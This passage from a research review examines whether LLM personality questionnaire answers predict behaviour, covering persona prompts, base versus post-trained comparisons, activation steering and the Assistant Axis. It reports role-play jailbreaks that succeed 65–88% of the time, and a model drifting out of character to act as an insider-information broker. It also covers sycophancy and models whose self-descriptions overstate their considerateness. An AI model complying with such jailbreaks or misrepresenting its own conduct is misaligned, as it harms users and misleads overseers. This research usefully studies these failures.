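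Larger models did better. The share of links in the human direction was 43 to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance, and one such result among twelve models could be luck. But the two commercial models are now old, and if the trend with size is real, the chance-level average is a poor guide to current assistants.

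The per-model figures are also weak evidence against a stable character. The analysis related variation in a model's trait scores, across prompts, temperatures and runs, to variation in its conduct. A model with a very stable character would have little variation of either kind. If it scored between 4.5 and 4.7 on agreeableness in every condition, the analysis would have almost no variation to relate to its conduct, even if the model was always as kind as it claimed. Comparing different models, or a base model with its post-trained version, would avoid this problem, but Han and colleagues did not run the behavioural tasks on their base models.

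The tasks also may not measure the traits. Han and colleagues expect agreeable respondents to be more sycophantic, as agreeable people tend to be. But a developer might want a warm assistant that doesn't abandon a moral judgement just because a user disagrees. If the training succeeded, the assistant would score high on agreeableness and low on sycophancy, which their analysis would count as a mismatch. A simpler weakness of the card task is that the model has nothing to lose.

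### Telling a model to be agreeable

In the second experiment, Han and colleagues told the models to adopt an agreeable persona, using three established prompting methods, and measured how well self-reported agreeableness and sycophancy each distinguished the persona runs from the default ones. Self-reported agreeableness distinguished them very well, with standardised coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4, while the coefficients for sycophancy ran from −0.05 to 0.32. A persona of strong self-regulation likewise raised self-reported self-regulation (2.2 to 2.9) but had no significant effect on risk-taking (−0.14 to 0.20).

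Han and colleagues conclude that persona prompts change what models say about themselves but have little or inconsistent effect on what they do. For sycophancy, "inconsistent" is more accurate, because at least one prompting method had a highly significant effect, though it was far smaller than the change in self-description. A sentence in the prompt can therefore greatly raise self-reported agreeableness while hardly changing a behaviour that goes with agreeableness in people. A rise of the same size after post-training could, in principle, also come with little change in behaviour.

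*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* objects to this whole line of work on the grounds that broad traits predict specific behaviours weakly even in people, and that earlier studies gave the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with poorly matched contexts. It compares the Big Five with the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological framework for measuring someone's intention to perform a particular act. For instance, asking a model whether it intends to correct a mistaken user is much closer to the conduct being studied than asking whether it is considerate.

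When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific measure matched the models' conduct about as well as it matches people's, but the Big Five did not. In separate conversations, the match held for implicit bias, which training shapes, but broke down for sycophancy, which depends heavily on the prompt. So models can sometimes predict their own conduct. This doesn't make Big Five scores reliable, since they failed to match conduct even within the same conversation, but a mismatch on broad traits isn't evidence that models know nothing about how they will act.

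### Advice about real dilemmas

Questionnaire answers and conduct have to be measured on the same trait, which is easiest when the scenarios come directly from the questionnaire. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, did this for empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They turned questionnaire items into advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that people who are upset should do so. They dropped items that can't become advice, such as one about sweating when anxious, and wrote 16 dilemmas for each of the remaining 155. Each dilemma has two actions, one that follows the advice and one that goes against it.

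Three people checked every dilemma, and ten others chose the better action in each of the 2,262 that passed. The 25 models were told to commit to one action and wrote free-text replies, which another model matched to actions. The researchers checked 100 of these matches by hand and agreed with all of them.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-descriptions with their advice, using only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed so that a model couldn't pick an obviously correct answer. All 25 models rated their own impulsiveness below 4 out of 7, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

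That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. In dilemmas chosen because people disagree about them, people pick the impulsive action between 30% and 70% of the time, so a model that picks it 55% of the time may be no more impulsive than they are. There is also no standard for which advice rate should correspond to a self-rating of 3. Comparing models with each other avoids this problem. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not give more advice reflecting that trait than models that rated themselves lower, which agrees with what Contreras found using items written for language models.

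The same data bear on the claim that flattering answers hide variable conduct. Where people split evenly, repeated replies from one model recommended the same action more than 91% of the time on average. Single replies from ten models of different families agreed at least 83% of the time. So post-trained models behave fairly consistently in the same situation, even if their behaviour doesn't match their self-description. Their behaviour could still vary a great deal between situations, and the data include no base models, so it is impossible to tell whether this consistency came from post-training.

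### Which replies a model finds probable

Song and colleagues use the generation-probability profile, a measure that works for both base and post-trained models. The queries come from chatbot conversations, a Reddit archive and the advice column Dear Abby. The tags are based on ratings and inventory scores from 681 people.

Here is how a score comes about, with invented numbers. One query has two replies tagged as agreeable, and the model gives them log-probabilities of −150 and −170, an average of −160. A second query has one such reply, at −200. The agreeableness score is the average of −160 and −200, which is −180. If openness scores −170, the model ranks openness above agreeableness. The last step compares this ranking with the one from the inventory:

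| Trait | Rank on the inventory | Rank in generation | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Openness | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Conscientiousness | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Extraversion | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Neuroticism | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ traits with rank differences $d_i$ is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 10}{5\times 24}=0.5$$

Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones average 0. Song and colleagues calculated this for eight post-trained models, using the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 and a shorter inventory of each kind, the PVQ-21 and BFI-10:

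| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| PVQ-40 with PVQ-21 | 0.74 |
| Generation with PVQ-40 | 0.31 |
| Generation with PVQ-21 | 0.28 |
| BFI-44 with BFI-10 | 0.77 |
| Generation with BFI-44 | 0.26 |
| Generation with BFI-10 | 0.11 |

The inventories agree with each other far better than with the generation profiles, and the gap is statistically significant for both values and traits. These are averages, and individual models differ widely. With the BFI-44, the correlation was 0.90 for one Qwen model and −0.50 for another. The figures for single models are rough, because swapping two neighbouring traits in a ranking of five changes the correlation by 0.1.

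A model's exact profile also depends on how the scoring handles reply length. Song and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so a long reply tends to score lower than a short one regardless of content. When they used the average per token instead, agreement with the inventories stayed low for traits (0.17 and 0.14) and fell to slightly below zero for values, so the mismatch doesn't depend on the scoring. The neuroticism results are especially weak because only five queries have a reply tagged for it, compared with 53 for agreeableness.

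Persona prompts had the same uneven effect here as in Han and colleagues' experiment. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as someone male or female, young or old, left- or right-wing, and with or without a university education. They compared the resulting changes in values with the differences between such groups in the European Social Survey. On a scale from −1 (opposite changes) to 1 (the same changes), the PVQ-40 answers scored 0.60 and the generation profiles −0.03. The personas did change the probabilities the models assigned to replies, but these changes were unrelated to the differences between the actual groups.

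### Whether prepared replies are a fair test

A model might never write any of the five replies it has to evaluate. To check, Song and colleagues had each model write ten replies of its own to every query, then ranked all fifteen by probability. The best prepared reply had a median rank of 4, which suggests that the prepared replies are generally reasonable. But for both Gemma3 models the median was 11, so all ten of the model's own replies were usually more probable than any prepared one, and the profile compares replies that these models would rarely write.

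A comparison based on prepared replies can still be useful, because a model can reveal a preference between two replies even when it would give neither unprompted. Song and colleagues avoided free replies because someone has to judge which trait each one expresses, and they consider such judgements too unreliable. Taubenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the models write freely and asking the judge only which of two actions the model had recommended. Both studies found a poor match between the models' replies and their self-descriptions, so the use of prepared replies is unlikely to be the whole reason for it.

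The human check is more of a problem. Song and colleagues took 559 of the people who had rated the replies, learned the tags from four fifths of them, and tested whether the questionnaires of the remaining fifth predicted which replies they identified with. They did for both values and traits (p = 0.001), but very weakly, with partial correlations of 0.060 for values and 0.034 for traits, or about 0.4% and 0.1% of the remaining variation in single ratings. Averaging over many replies would raise these figures, but most participants saw only eight queries, too few to build a profile of each person, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 0.26 or 0.31. People also rated replies that they read, while the models' scores come from the probability of producing them.

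Song and colleagues also tested whether replies that share a tag get similar scores. On the inventories, the value or trait an item measures explained about half of the variation in the models' answers (52.6% for the PVQ-40 and 49.2% for the BFI-44), while random grouping would explain 23.1% and 9.3%. In the generation profiles, the tags explained no more than random grouping would. The researchers take this as a sign that questionnaire answers are consistent because the models recognise the items rather than because they have a stable disposition.

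For values, the human ratings support this interpretation. The tags explained 8.4% of the variation in people's ratings of the same replies, against 2.3% by chance, so the replies contain some structure that the models' probabilities lack. For the Big Five, the human ratings had no significant structure either. Since the method couldn't detect these traits in people, its failure to detect them in models is very weak evidence that models lack them.

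### Items that hide what they measure

Post-trained models easily recognise what an ordinary questionnaire item is meant to measure. Song and colleagues showed them items with definitions of the traits and values and asked whether each item measured each trait or value. On a scale where 1 means perfect identification, the average score was 0.69 to 0.83 for the four inventories and 0.09 for the real queries and replies.

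To test whether this recognition shapes the answers, the researchers reworded all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 so that what they measured was less obvious, but kept the keying and the answer format. "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. An item about wanting to be rich became one about a bank balance that keeps growing and a house, car and watch that most people could never afford.

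On the rewritten BFI-44, the trait explained 24.1% of the variation in the models' answers, down from 49.2%, and the share fell in all eight models. On the rewritten PVQ-40, the share explained by the value fell less, from 52.6% to 43.2%, and in only five of the eight models. The rewritten items also agreed better with the generation profiles, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.31 to 0.42 for values and from 0.26 to 0.46 for traits.

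The second result is more interesting, because making the items vaguer would also make the answers less consistent but wouldn't normally make them better predictors of something else. The rise fits the idea that recognising the target distorts a model's answers. Another explanation is that the new items describe concrete actions, as the queries do, so the two measures have more in common. One could separate these explanations by writing concrete items whose target is as obvious as in the original items, such as "drives a sick neighbour to hospital because helping others matters to them", and checking whether agreement with the generation profile still rises.

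Hiding what an item measures also doesn't hide which answer looks good. A rewritten benevolence item describes someone whose friends call them first when stranded at the airport, which still sounds better than the alternative. The rewriting barely hid the values in the PVQ-40, where the models' identification score fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. This may be why the PVQ-40's results changed less.

### Four models before and after post-training

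To find out what post-training does, Song and colleagues compared four base models with their post-trained versions: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B. They gave both versions the same plain prompts, without dialogue markers, and read the answers from the probabilities of the numbered options, averaged over both directions of the scale. These prompts suit the base models better. The post-trained versions' value profiles from the plain prompts had rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.98 with their profiles from the normal format.

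After post-training, the questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 cases. On average, benevolence rose by 1.08 points, universalism by 0.98 and agreeableness by 0.56. The corresponding generation scores rose in seven cases, fell in five and did not change on average.

The questionnaire and generation results use different kinds of score, so the split between words and conduct may not be as clean as it looks. The questionnaire figures are raw points, while the generation figures are standardised to measure each value relative to the model's others, so they can't show a rise in all values at once. A model that starts rating every PVQ-40 portrait higher gains raw points on benevolence and universalism without valuing them any more than before. Gemma3-4B gained 2.22 points on benevolence and 2.14 on universalism, and some of that could well be a general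 rise in ratings. The agreeableness result is less likely to reflect such a rise, since that scale has nearly balanced keying.

A second analysis treats both sides alike. For each pair, Song and colleagues standardised the ten value scores before and after post-training and subtracted one set from the other. The result is a list of ten changes, which says which values gained ground and which lost it. They did this once with the generation profile and once with the PVQ-40. To compare two such lists, $u$ and $v$, they used the cosine:

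$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_j u_jv_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}$$

Because standardised changes average zero, this equals an ordinary correlation across the ten values. It is 1 if the same values gain and lose in the same proportions, 0 if the changes are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

The changes in the generation profiles were similar from one pair to the next, with cosines of 0.61 to 0.97 and an average of 0.78. But within a pair, the change in the generation profile did not resemble the change in the questionnaire profile, with cosines of −0.30 to 0.14 and an average of −0.10. Post-training seems to move the models' replies in a common direction, which differs from the direction in which their self-descriptions move.

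The high figure shows that the generation profiles match each other across models, which they wouldn't do if they were mostly noise, so noise in those profiles is not a good explanation for the low figure. Noise in the questionnaire changes could still explain it, and Song and colleagues don't report how similar those changes were across pairs.

However, the 0.78 may overstate how similarly the models' values changed. The four pairs come from two model families. The scores are also sums over tokens, and post-training might make any text that isn't in the assistant's style less probable. If it lowered the log-probability of every token in the prepared replies by 0.5, and replies tagged for power averaged 80 tokens while those tagged for benevolence averaged 60, the power replies would lose 40 and the benevolence replies 30. Benevolence would then gain on power in every pair, even though the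 model's preference between them hadn't changed. Repeating the matched-pair analysis with per-token averages would show how much of the 0.78 comes from length.

### What the pairs do to the three readings

In the simplest version of the character reading, one character produces both a model's questionnaire answers and its replies, so post-training should change them together and bring the model's questionnaire profile closer to its generation profile. The matched pairs don't support this. For values, the average rank correlation between the two profiles rose only from 0.32 to 0.34. For the Big Five, it fell from 0.53 to 0.28 and didn't rise in any of the four pairs. Five traits and four pairs are too few to conclude that post-training makes models describe themselves less accurately, but there is no sign that it makes them more accurate.

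A weaker version of the claim is still possible. Post-training may create a character with its own way of replying, which would explain the common direction, and that character may describe itself wrongly. In that case, the questionnaire score is evidence about the character's self-image, and someone who wants to know how the model behaves needs other evidence.

The self-presentation reading explains the mismatch more easily, and the rewritten items also support it. On the original PVQ-40, post-training raised the average share of variation in answers explained by the values from 41.7% to 61.3%, with an increase in all four pairs. On the rewritten items, the share stayed at about 45%. The answers therefore became more orderly mainly where the value was easy to recognise. If the assistant had really come to care more about benevolence than power, its answers should have become more orderly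 on both sets of items.

All four pairs differed in the predicted direction, which gives p = 0.0625. That is the lowest value the test allows with four pairs, and it is not conventionally significant. The BFI-44 figure showed no such pattern, rising by 28 percentage points in one pair and falling by 36 in another. The finding therefore applies to values and not yet to the traits that most before-and-after scores are based on.

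The self-presentation reading also claims that variable conduct carries over from the base model, but this has less support. If post-training left conduct alone, the changes in the generation profiles should have been small and haphazard, but they were similar across pairs. Much of each profile stayed the same after post-training, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.94 between the base and post-trained versions, though some of this is unavoidable because both versions evaluate the same replies with the same lengths. None of these figures measures how much a model's conduct varies between contexts, which is what the claim is about.

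The rewritten items are evidence against the format reading, at least for values. They use the same scale as the originals, so if post-training had only taught the models to use that scale properly, their answers should have become more orderly on both sets. A general tendency to give higher ratings can still explain part of the rise in raw benevolence and universalism scores, but it does not affect the −0.10, because standardising removes that tendency.

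### Training a trait on purpose

In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used preference optimisation to train a "Thinking" and a "Feeling" version of each of four small post-trained models. The labels come from the Myers–Briggs typology, a popular scheme for sorting people into personality types. "Thinking" means deciding by logic and consistency, and "Feeling" means deciding by personal values and concern for others. The training data paired each of 12,159 instructions with one reply of each kind, and each version learned to prefer the replies that matched its label. Because both versions trained on the same texts, differences between them come from which replies the training favoured, not from the extra training itself.

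Training changed both the questionnaire answers and the conduct. In one model, the share of Feeling answers on a 46-item questionnaire was 63.0% before training, 82.6% in the Feeling version and 39.1% in the Thinking version. When Llama 3.2 3B recommended films, the Feeling version asked the user for more information in 74.8% of its replies and the Thinking version in 5.9%. When the same model interpreted indirect answers to yes/no questions, the Feeling version called 72.4% of them unclear and the Thinking version 2.7%. Scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge hardly changed, so a loss of ability doesn't explain the differences.

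Liu and colleagues then told each trained model to adopt the opposite tendency. In 73.9% of 138 comparisons, the model's conduct stayed on the side of its training. This figure reflects only direction, so a shift that had almost vanished would still count as retained. In one task, the model chooses between two machines with uncertain rewards. The original Llama 3.2 3B picked the machine it had seen less of in 74.3% of cases, and the Feeling version did so in 31.3%. When told to think logically, the Feeling version rose to 66.3%, close to the original model's rate but still on the Feeling side. In a lottery task, the same kind of instruction completely reversed the effect.

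The size of the change in questionnaire answers poorly predicted the size of the change in conduct. In every model that received both treatments, the prompts moved the questionnaire answers further than training did, often to above 90% or below 10% Feeling. In the machine task, however, the Thinking prompt moved the original Llama 3.2 3B by only 4.3 percentage points, while Thinking training moved it by 9.9. This fits the weak persona effects that Han and colleagues found, although the lottery result shows that prompts can sometimes change conduct a great deal.

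The tasks may not measure the trait. It makes sense that a Feeling assistant asks users more about what they want, but it is much less clear why it should avoid a machine it has seen less of. The training may have taught a broad manner, perhaps hesitant in one version and decisive in the other, which affects many choices that have little to do with logic or empathy.

Even so, the experiment supports a claim the character reading needs, that preference optimisation, a normal part of post-training, can shift self-description and conduct together. So the mismatch in Song and colleagues' pairs can't be a fixed limitation of language models or of this kind of training. It may come from what developers usually reward. Liu and colleagues' pairs contrasted two ways of handling the same situation, while ordinary post-training rewards many things at once, including a pleasant account of oneself. But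 their starting models were already assistants, so the training could build on whatever character ordinary post-training had left. Repeating it on a base model, with a control version trained on replies that don't differ in the trait, would show whether the link between answers and conduct depends on that earlier stage.

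## Looking for the character in the model's activations

Comparing a model's questionnaire answers with its behavior shows whether they match, but not what produces them. One internal state could shape both, or they could come from separate processes. Researchers can test this in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, by altering the internal state directly and observing how the output changes.

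### How researchers extract and test a direction

For each token it reads or writes, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates in turn. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Many properties of text, such as politeness, seem to correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers. The further the activations lie along the politeness direction, the more polite the text.

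A common recipe for finding such directions comes from the 2025 work of Chen and colleagues on "persona vectors", which Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe and adapt. The researcher writes two opposed instructions, such as one to be evil and one to be harmless, and has the model answer the same questions under each. A second model scores every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards replies that fail on either. The next step is to average the activations over the tokens of the remaining replies, at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

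$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$$

Suppose the activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and considerate replies averaged (3, 5) while inconsiderate ones averaged (0, 1). Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new reply with activations (2, 3) has a position of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6 along that direction. The considerate replies average 5.8 and the inconsiderate ones 0.8, so the new reply is slightly closer to the considerate average.

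That only reads the model's state. Steering changes it, by adding some of the direction to the activations while the model writes:

$$h\leftarrow h+c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical norm of the activations at that layer, and $c$ is the strength of the push as a fraction of $\mu$. Steering is necessary because the two sets of replies may differ in more than the trait. For example, considerate replies may also be longer, in which case the direction may mostly encode reply length. If adding the direction makes the model more considerate on new questions, and adding random directions of the same size does not, the direction has some causal connection with considerate replies.

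### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to map whole characters instead of single traits. They tested three post-trained models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) on 275 roles, ranging from gamer and consultant to oracle and ghost. Each role had five prompts, and the model answered 240 questions under each prompt, for 1,200 replies per role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work. They also collected replies from the model as itself.

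A judge model sorted the replies by whether the model played the role fully, played it partially (while still identifying as an AI), or didn't play it. The researchers averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-play, so a role could contribute two vectors. This gave between 377 and 463 vectors for each model. They then found the principal components, the directions along which these vectors vary most.

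It took only 4 components to capture 70% of the variation among characters in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the first component had evaluators, reviewers and consultants near one end and bards, ghosts or tricksters near the other, and the orderings of the roles along it correlated above 0.92 between models. The default assistant lay 3% of the way in from one end of this component's range, but at least 27% of the way in from either end on each of the next nine.

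The choice of roles may explain some of this. In a list with many theatrical characters, the roles are likely to differ in how much they resemble a helpful professional, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete. But the choice of roles can't by itself make one direction control what the model does, so the steering results matter more than the map of roles.

For steering, they used a simpler direction, the average activation for default replies minus the average for fully role-played replies, and called it the Assistant Axis. It lies close to the first component, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. They gave the models roles such as debugger or economist, steered them away from the Assistant end, and asked who they were. Qwen normally replied that it was a language model, but after steering, it said in the economist role that it was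 born in São Paulo. Llama took on human and nonhuman identities about equally often, and Gemma took on mostly nonhuman ones. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering also changed how the models behaved. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) that tell the model to play someone who would help with a harmful request. These worked 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Pushing the models toward the Assistant end significantly reduced the harmful replies, often because the model continued the conversation but gave harmless advice. So one direction affects both what a model says it is and what it does, as the character reading predicts. But "Who are you?" is a question about identity, and a model can correctly say that it is an AI assistant while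 overstating how considerate it is.

Lu and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 240 traits, which is closer to a personality inventory. The first component had calm, methodical and conscientious at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. In Llama, it ran more clearly from agreeable to antagonistic. This closely resembles the change in inventory scores after post-training, but it also looks like a list of good traits opposite a list of bad ones, so the component could encode how desirable a trait sounds as easily as it could encode character. To test this, people could rate the 240 trait words for desirability, and the researchers could then check whether the assistant still stands out among traits that sound equally good.

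### The same axis before post-training

In one of two comparisons with base models, Lu and colleagues gave base Gemma the replies that post-trained Gemma had written and repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The first three components were close to those of the post-trained model, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. They conclude that the axes of variation among characters probably exist before post-training. However, because both models processed the same text, the result shows only that base Gemma distinguishes a consultant's replies from a ghost's in much the same way as post-trained Gemma, not how it behaves when it generates its own text.

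For the other comparison, the researchers took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base versions, and had the base models continue phrases such as "I would describe myself as". Both described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma mentioned fewer traits associated with neuroticism and extraversion, while Llama mentioned fewer associated with openness.

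Pushing a base model toward the Assistant can therefore reproduce part of the trait change usually seen after post-training. The push raises agreeableness and, in Gemma, lowers neuroticism. It does not raise openness, which fell in the scenarios that Lee and colleagues used instead of a rating scale. If the rise in openness on the inventory came from the Assistant's character, the push should have raised openness in the base models too. Its failure to do so is only weak evidence that the rise has another source, because the result comes from two models and from free descriptions rather than item ratings.

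### Drift in long conversations

To find out how firmly the models stay in character, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like support, and philosophical discussion of AI. All three models being tested stayed near the Assistant end in the coding and writing conversations. They moved toward the opposite end in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever of three models played the user.

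The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position along the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The position seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before, although "drift" suggests a gradual slide. In one conversation, the user first told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, and Qwen complied. Later requests for ordinary explanations brought it back toward the Assistant end, and in half of the reruns it then refused to help obtain a fake passport.

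The researchers also asked 440 harmful questions after 2,750 different opening turns. When the model's reply to the opening turn was further from the Assistant end, it tended to give more harmful answers afterwards (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Distance alone was not enough to predict harm, since angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant but the demons gave more harmful answers.

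Lu and colleagues could also stop the movement. Their method, activation capping, leaves the activations alone unless their position along the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$, and then raises it to $\tau$:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

With a threshold of 5, capping raises an activation of 3.6 to 5 and leaves one of 6 unchanged. Capping reduced harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one replayed conversation, uncapped Qwen had called a user with worried relatives "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped model hedged and suggested healthier behaviour.

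Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model into one region of the space of characters but "only loosely tethers" it there. Their evidence supports this for the three models they tested, in conversations with simulated users. It fits better with a character that is stable in its usual settings than with one that governs everything the model writes. It doesn't show that the variation in a model's position comes from the base model, because they didn't measure how much a base model's position varies across the same conversations.

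For questionnaires, the kinds of message that caused drift may matter more than how far the models drifted. Short, bounded requests kept the models at the Assistant end, and emotional disclosures moved them away. An instruction to rate one statement from 1 to 5 is a very short, bounded request. If it has the same effect, a questionnaire measures the model when it is most like the Assistant, and the score could be accurate for that state but wrong about how the model behaves with a user in distress.

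### Persona vectors and the stages of training

Each persona vector tracks one trait, unlike the Assistant Axis, which is a single direction for the whole character. Chen and colleagues extracted persona vectors from replies to contrasting prompts, and Lu and colleagues report that the vectors also detect changes in behaviour caused by fine-tuning. A direction found with prompts can therefore track how training changes the same trait, which is useful for comparing scores from before and after training.

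Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four such vectors (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the training of OLMo-3 7B, whose developers published its intermediate versions. For the evil vector, they described a character called Alex who intends harm and had the base versions continue a story about what Alex does with a neighbour's lost wallet, rather than telling the model to be evil. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The earliest had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with their final versions, but they could still steer the post-trained model. The results were qualitatively similar in Apertus 8B.

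Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of steering toward impoliteness. Steering toward evil and sycophancy lost strength only after preference optimisation, and the final reinforcement learning stage had little further effect. This fits the earlier finding from TRAIT that agreeableness rose almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning, since polite example dialogues would both raise agreeableness and make a model harder to steer toward impoliteness. But the two results come from different models and measures, and a model that is harder to steer toward impoliteness isn't necessarily more polite without steering.

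Moskvoretskii and colleagues take their results as support for the persona selection model's claim that post-training brings out an existing character instead of building one. For a reader with an inventory score, finding a kindness direction in a post-trained model proves very little, because the base model probably had it too. The important questions are whether post-training changed the model's position along that direction, and whether that position affects both the ratings and the conduct.

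### What happens when the model fills in a form

Lu et al. and Chen et al. found their directions in open-ended replies, not in questionnaire answers. The same character may shape both a three-paragraph reply and a single-digit questionnaire answer, or it may have little influence on the digit.

*Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) contains a small hint of this. To find features of Llama 3.3 70B associated with the dark traits, Berg and Lulla used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. They took 140 items from dark-trait questionnaires and compared answers given as a manipulative person with answers given as a kind one. They report in the appendix that terse answers like "I strongly agree" produced no meaningful contrast, while answers of two or three sentences did.

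The note is too limited to show that rating an item doesn't engage the traits. It gives no figures and covers only one model and one way of finding features. The contrast could also disappear because a terse answer has only a few tokens and both personas use the same ones, agreeing with some items and disagreeing with others. This could happen even if the model drew on its character just before answering. A fairer test would also ask for equally short answers with some content, such as "help him" and "ignore him". If those produced a contrast and the ratings did not, the rating format would be the more likely cause.

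*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B complete a 50-item Big Five inventory as each of 406 fictional characters, then looked for directions in its activations that correspond to the five scores. Scores vary far more across characters than across repeated answers from one assistant, which makes such directions easier to find but leaves open whether the model uses them when it answers as the assistant.

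In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) recorded the activations of eight post-trained models before and after asking for a rating. They ran 100 ten-turn conversations per model and used directions in the activations to measure four states, including happiness and interest. At each turn they asked the model to rate the state from 0 to 9, without leaving the question in the conversation. Even counting only the cases where the measured state and the rating were significantly related in the expected way, the state before the question explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, and the state just after it explained nearly 14%.

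Asking a model to rate its state moved the activations by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the conversation's actual next message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved them just as far. Some shift is expected because a model about to write a digit is doing something different from one about to write a paragraph, so the shift needn't be a change of mood. Steering along the directions changed the ratings as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, but most ratings were tied at least as closely to some other state's direction as to their own. These were passing states rather than traits, but researchers who record activations only while a model answers an item still risk studying a state that the item created.

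### Steering answers and conduct with the same direction

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, come closest to the experiment that would separate the three readings. They steered four post-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured both self-description and conduct under the same steering. For self-description, they used the BFI-44, scored for the profile of a risk-taker, and DOSPERT, a questionnaire about willingness to take risks. For conduct, they had the models play a card game and a balloon-pumping game, in which going further earns more but risks a loss.

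They built directions from four kinds of material and compared each with random directions. They counted an effect if it went the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions.

| Source of the direction | Self-description | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or Big Five profiles | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in the games | weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 |
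| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

Directions built from trait descriptions thus changed what the models said about themselves but not how they played the games, even at much higher strengths. Instructions seemed to change both. But when the researchers removed surface cues, such as choosing larger quantities, only 32% of the instructions' effect on the games remained. Combining a direction that changed a model's answers with one that changed its behavior could also make the model describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse.

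This counts against the simple character reading, which predicts that a single risk-taking trait governs both. It supports the self-presentation reading less clearly, because a description of an adventurous person resembles the questionnaire items more than it resembles a card game. Kocielnik and colleagues say the description and the items may share features even without sharing words. The trait directions may work on questionnaires because the descriptions and the questionnaires both use personality language.

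Directions derived from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so they probably encode how to play that particular game. If the models have no general tendency to take risks, a description of risk-taking has nothing to match. They could still have a general tendency to be kind, since post-training rewards kindness across thousands of unrelated requests.

Berg and Lulla report a similar split, but they measured behaviour with another set of ratings. The model rated 12 short scenarios from 1 to 5 under a prompt saying it was taking a personality questionnaire, and each condition had only five runs. Steering with features chosen by searching for labels such as "narcissistic" raised the SD3 score from 2.56 to 2.96 but left the average scenario rating almost unchanged. Steering with features chosen by contrasting answers raised both. The label-based features also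 more than doubled how often the model endorsed harm in moral dilemmas, so they affected more than self-description. Steering with the contrastive features in the kind direction raised harm endorsement too, which suggests that some of the rise came from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

### An experiment to separate the readings

A decisive version of the experiment would use matched base and post-trained models, as Song and colleagues did for answers and replies, and record activations in both during questionnaire items and ordinary tasks. It would then steer along four directions, one at a time, each derived from a contrast that excludes the other three as far as possible.

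| Direction | Contrast | What steering should do if this is the source of the score change |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Considerate and inconsiderate replies to ordinary requests | Agreeableness ratings and considerate conduct move together |
| Assistant | Default replies and role-played ones | Several traits move together, in both ratings and conduct |
| Assessment recognition | The same item with and without a sentence naming it as part of a personality test | Ratings move toward the desirable side, conduct hardly moves |
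| Answer format | Statements about the weather, with a request for a rating or for a comment | Ratings move even on meaningless items, free replies don't |

The third contrast is based on Salecha and colleagues' finding that naming the survey was enough to shift GPT-4's answers. It needs a control sentence that names a different survey, such as one about cooking, so that the direction doesn't merely encode the word "survey".

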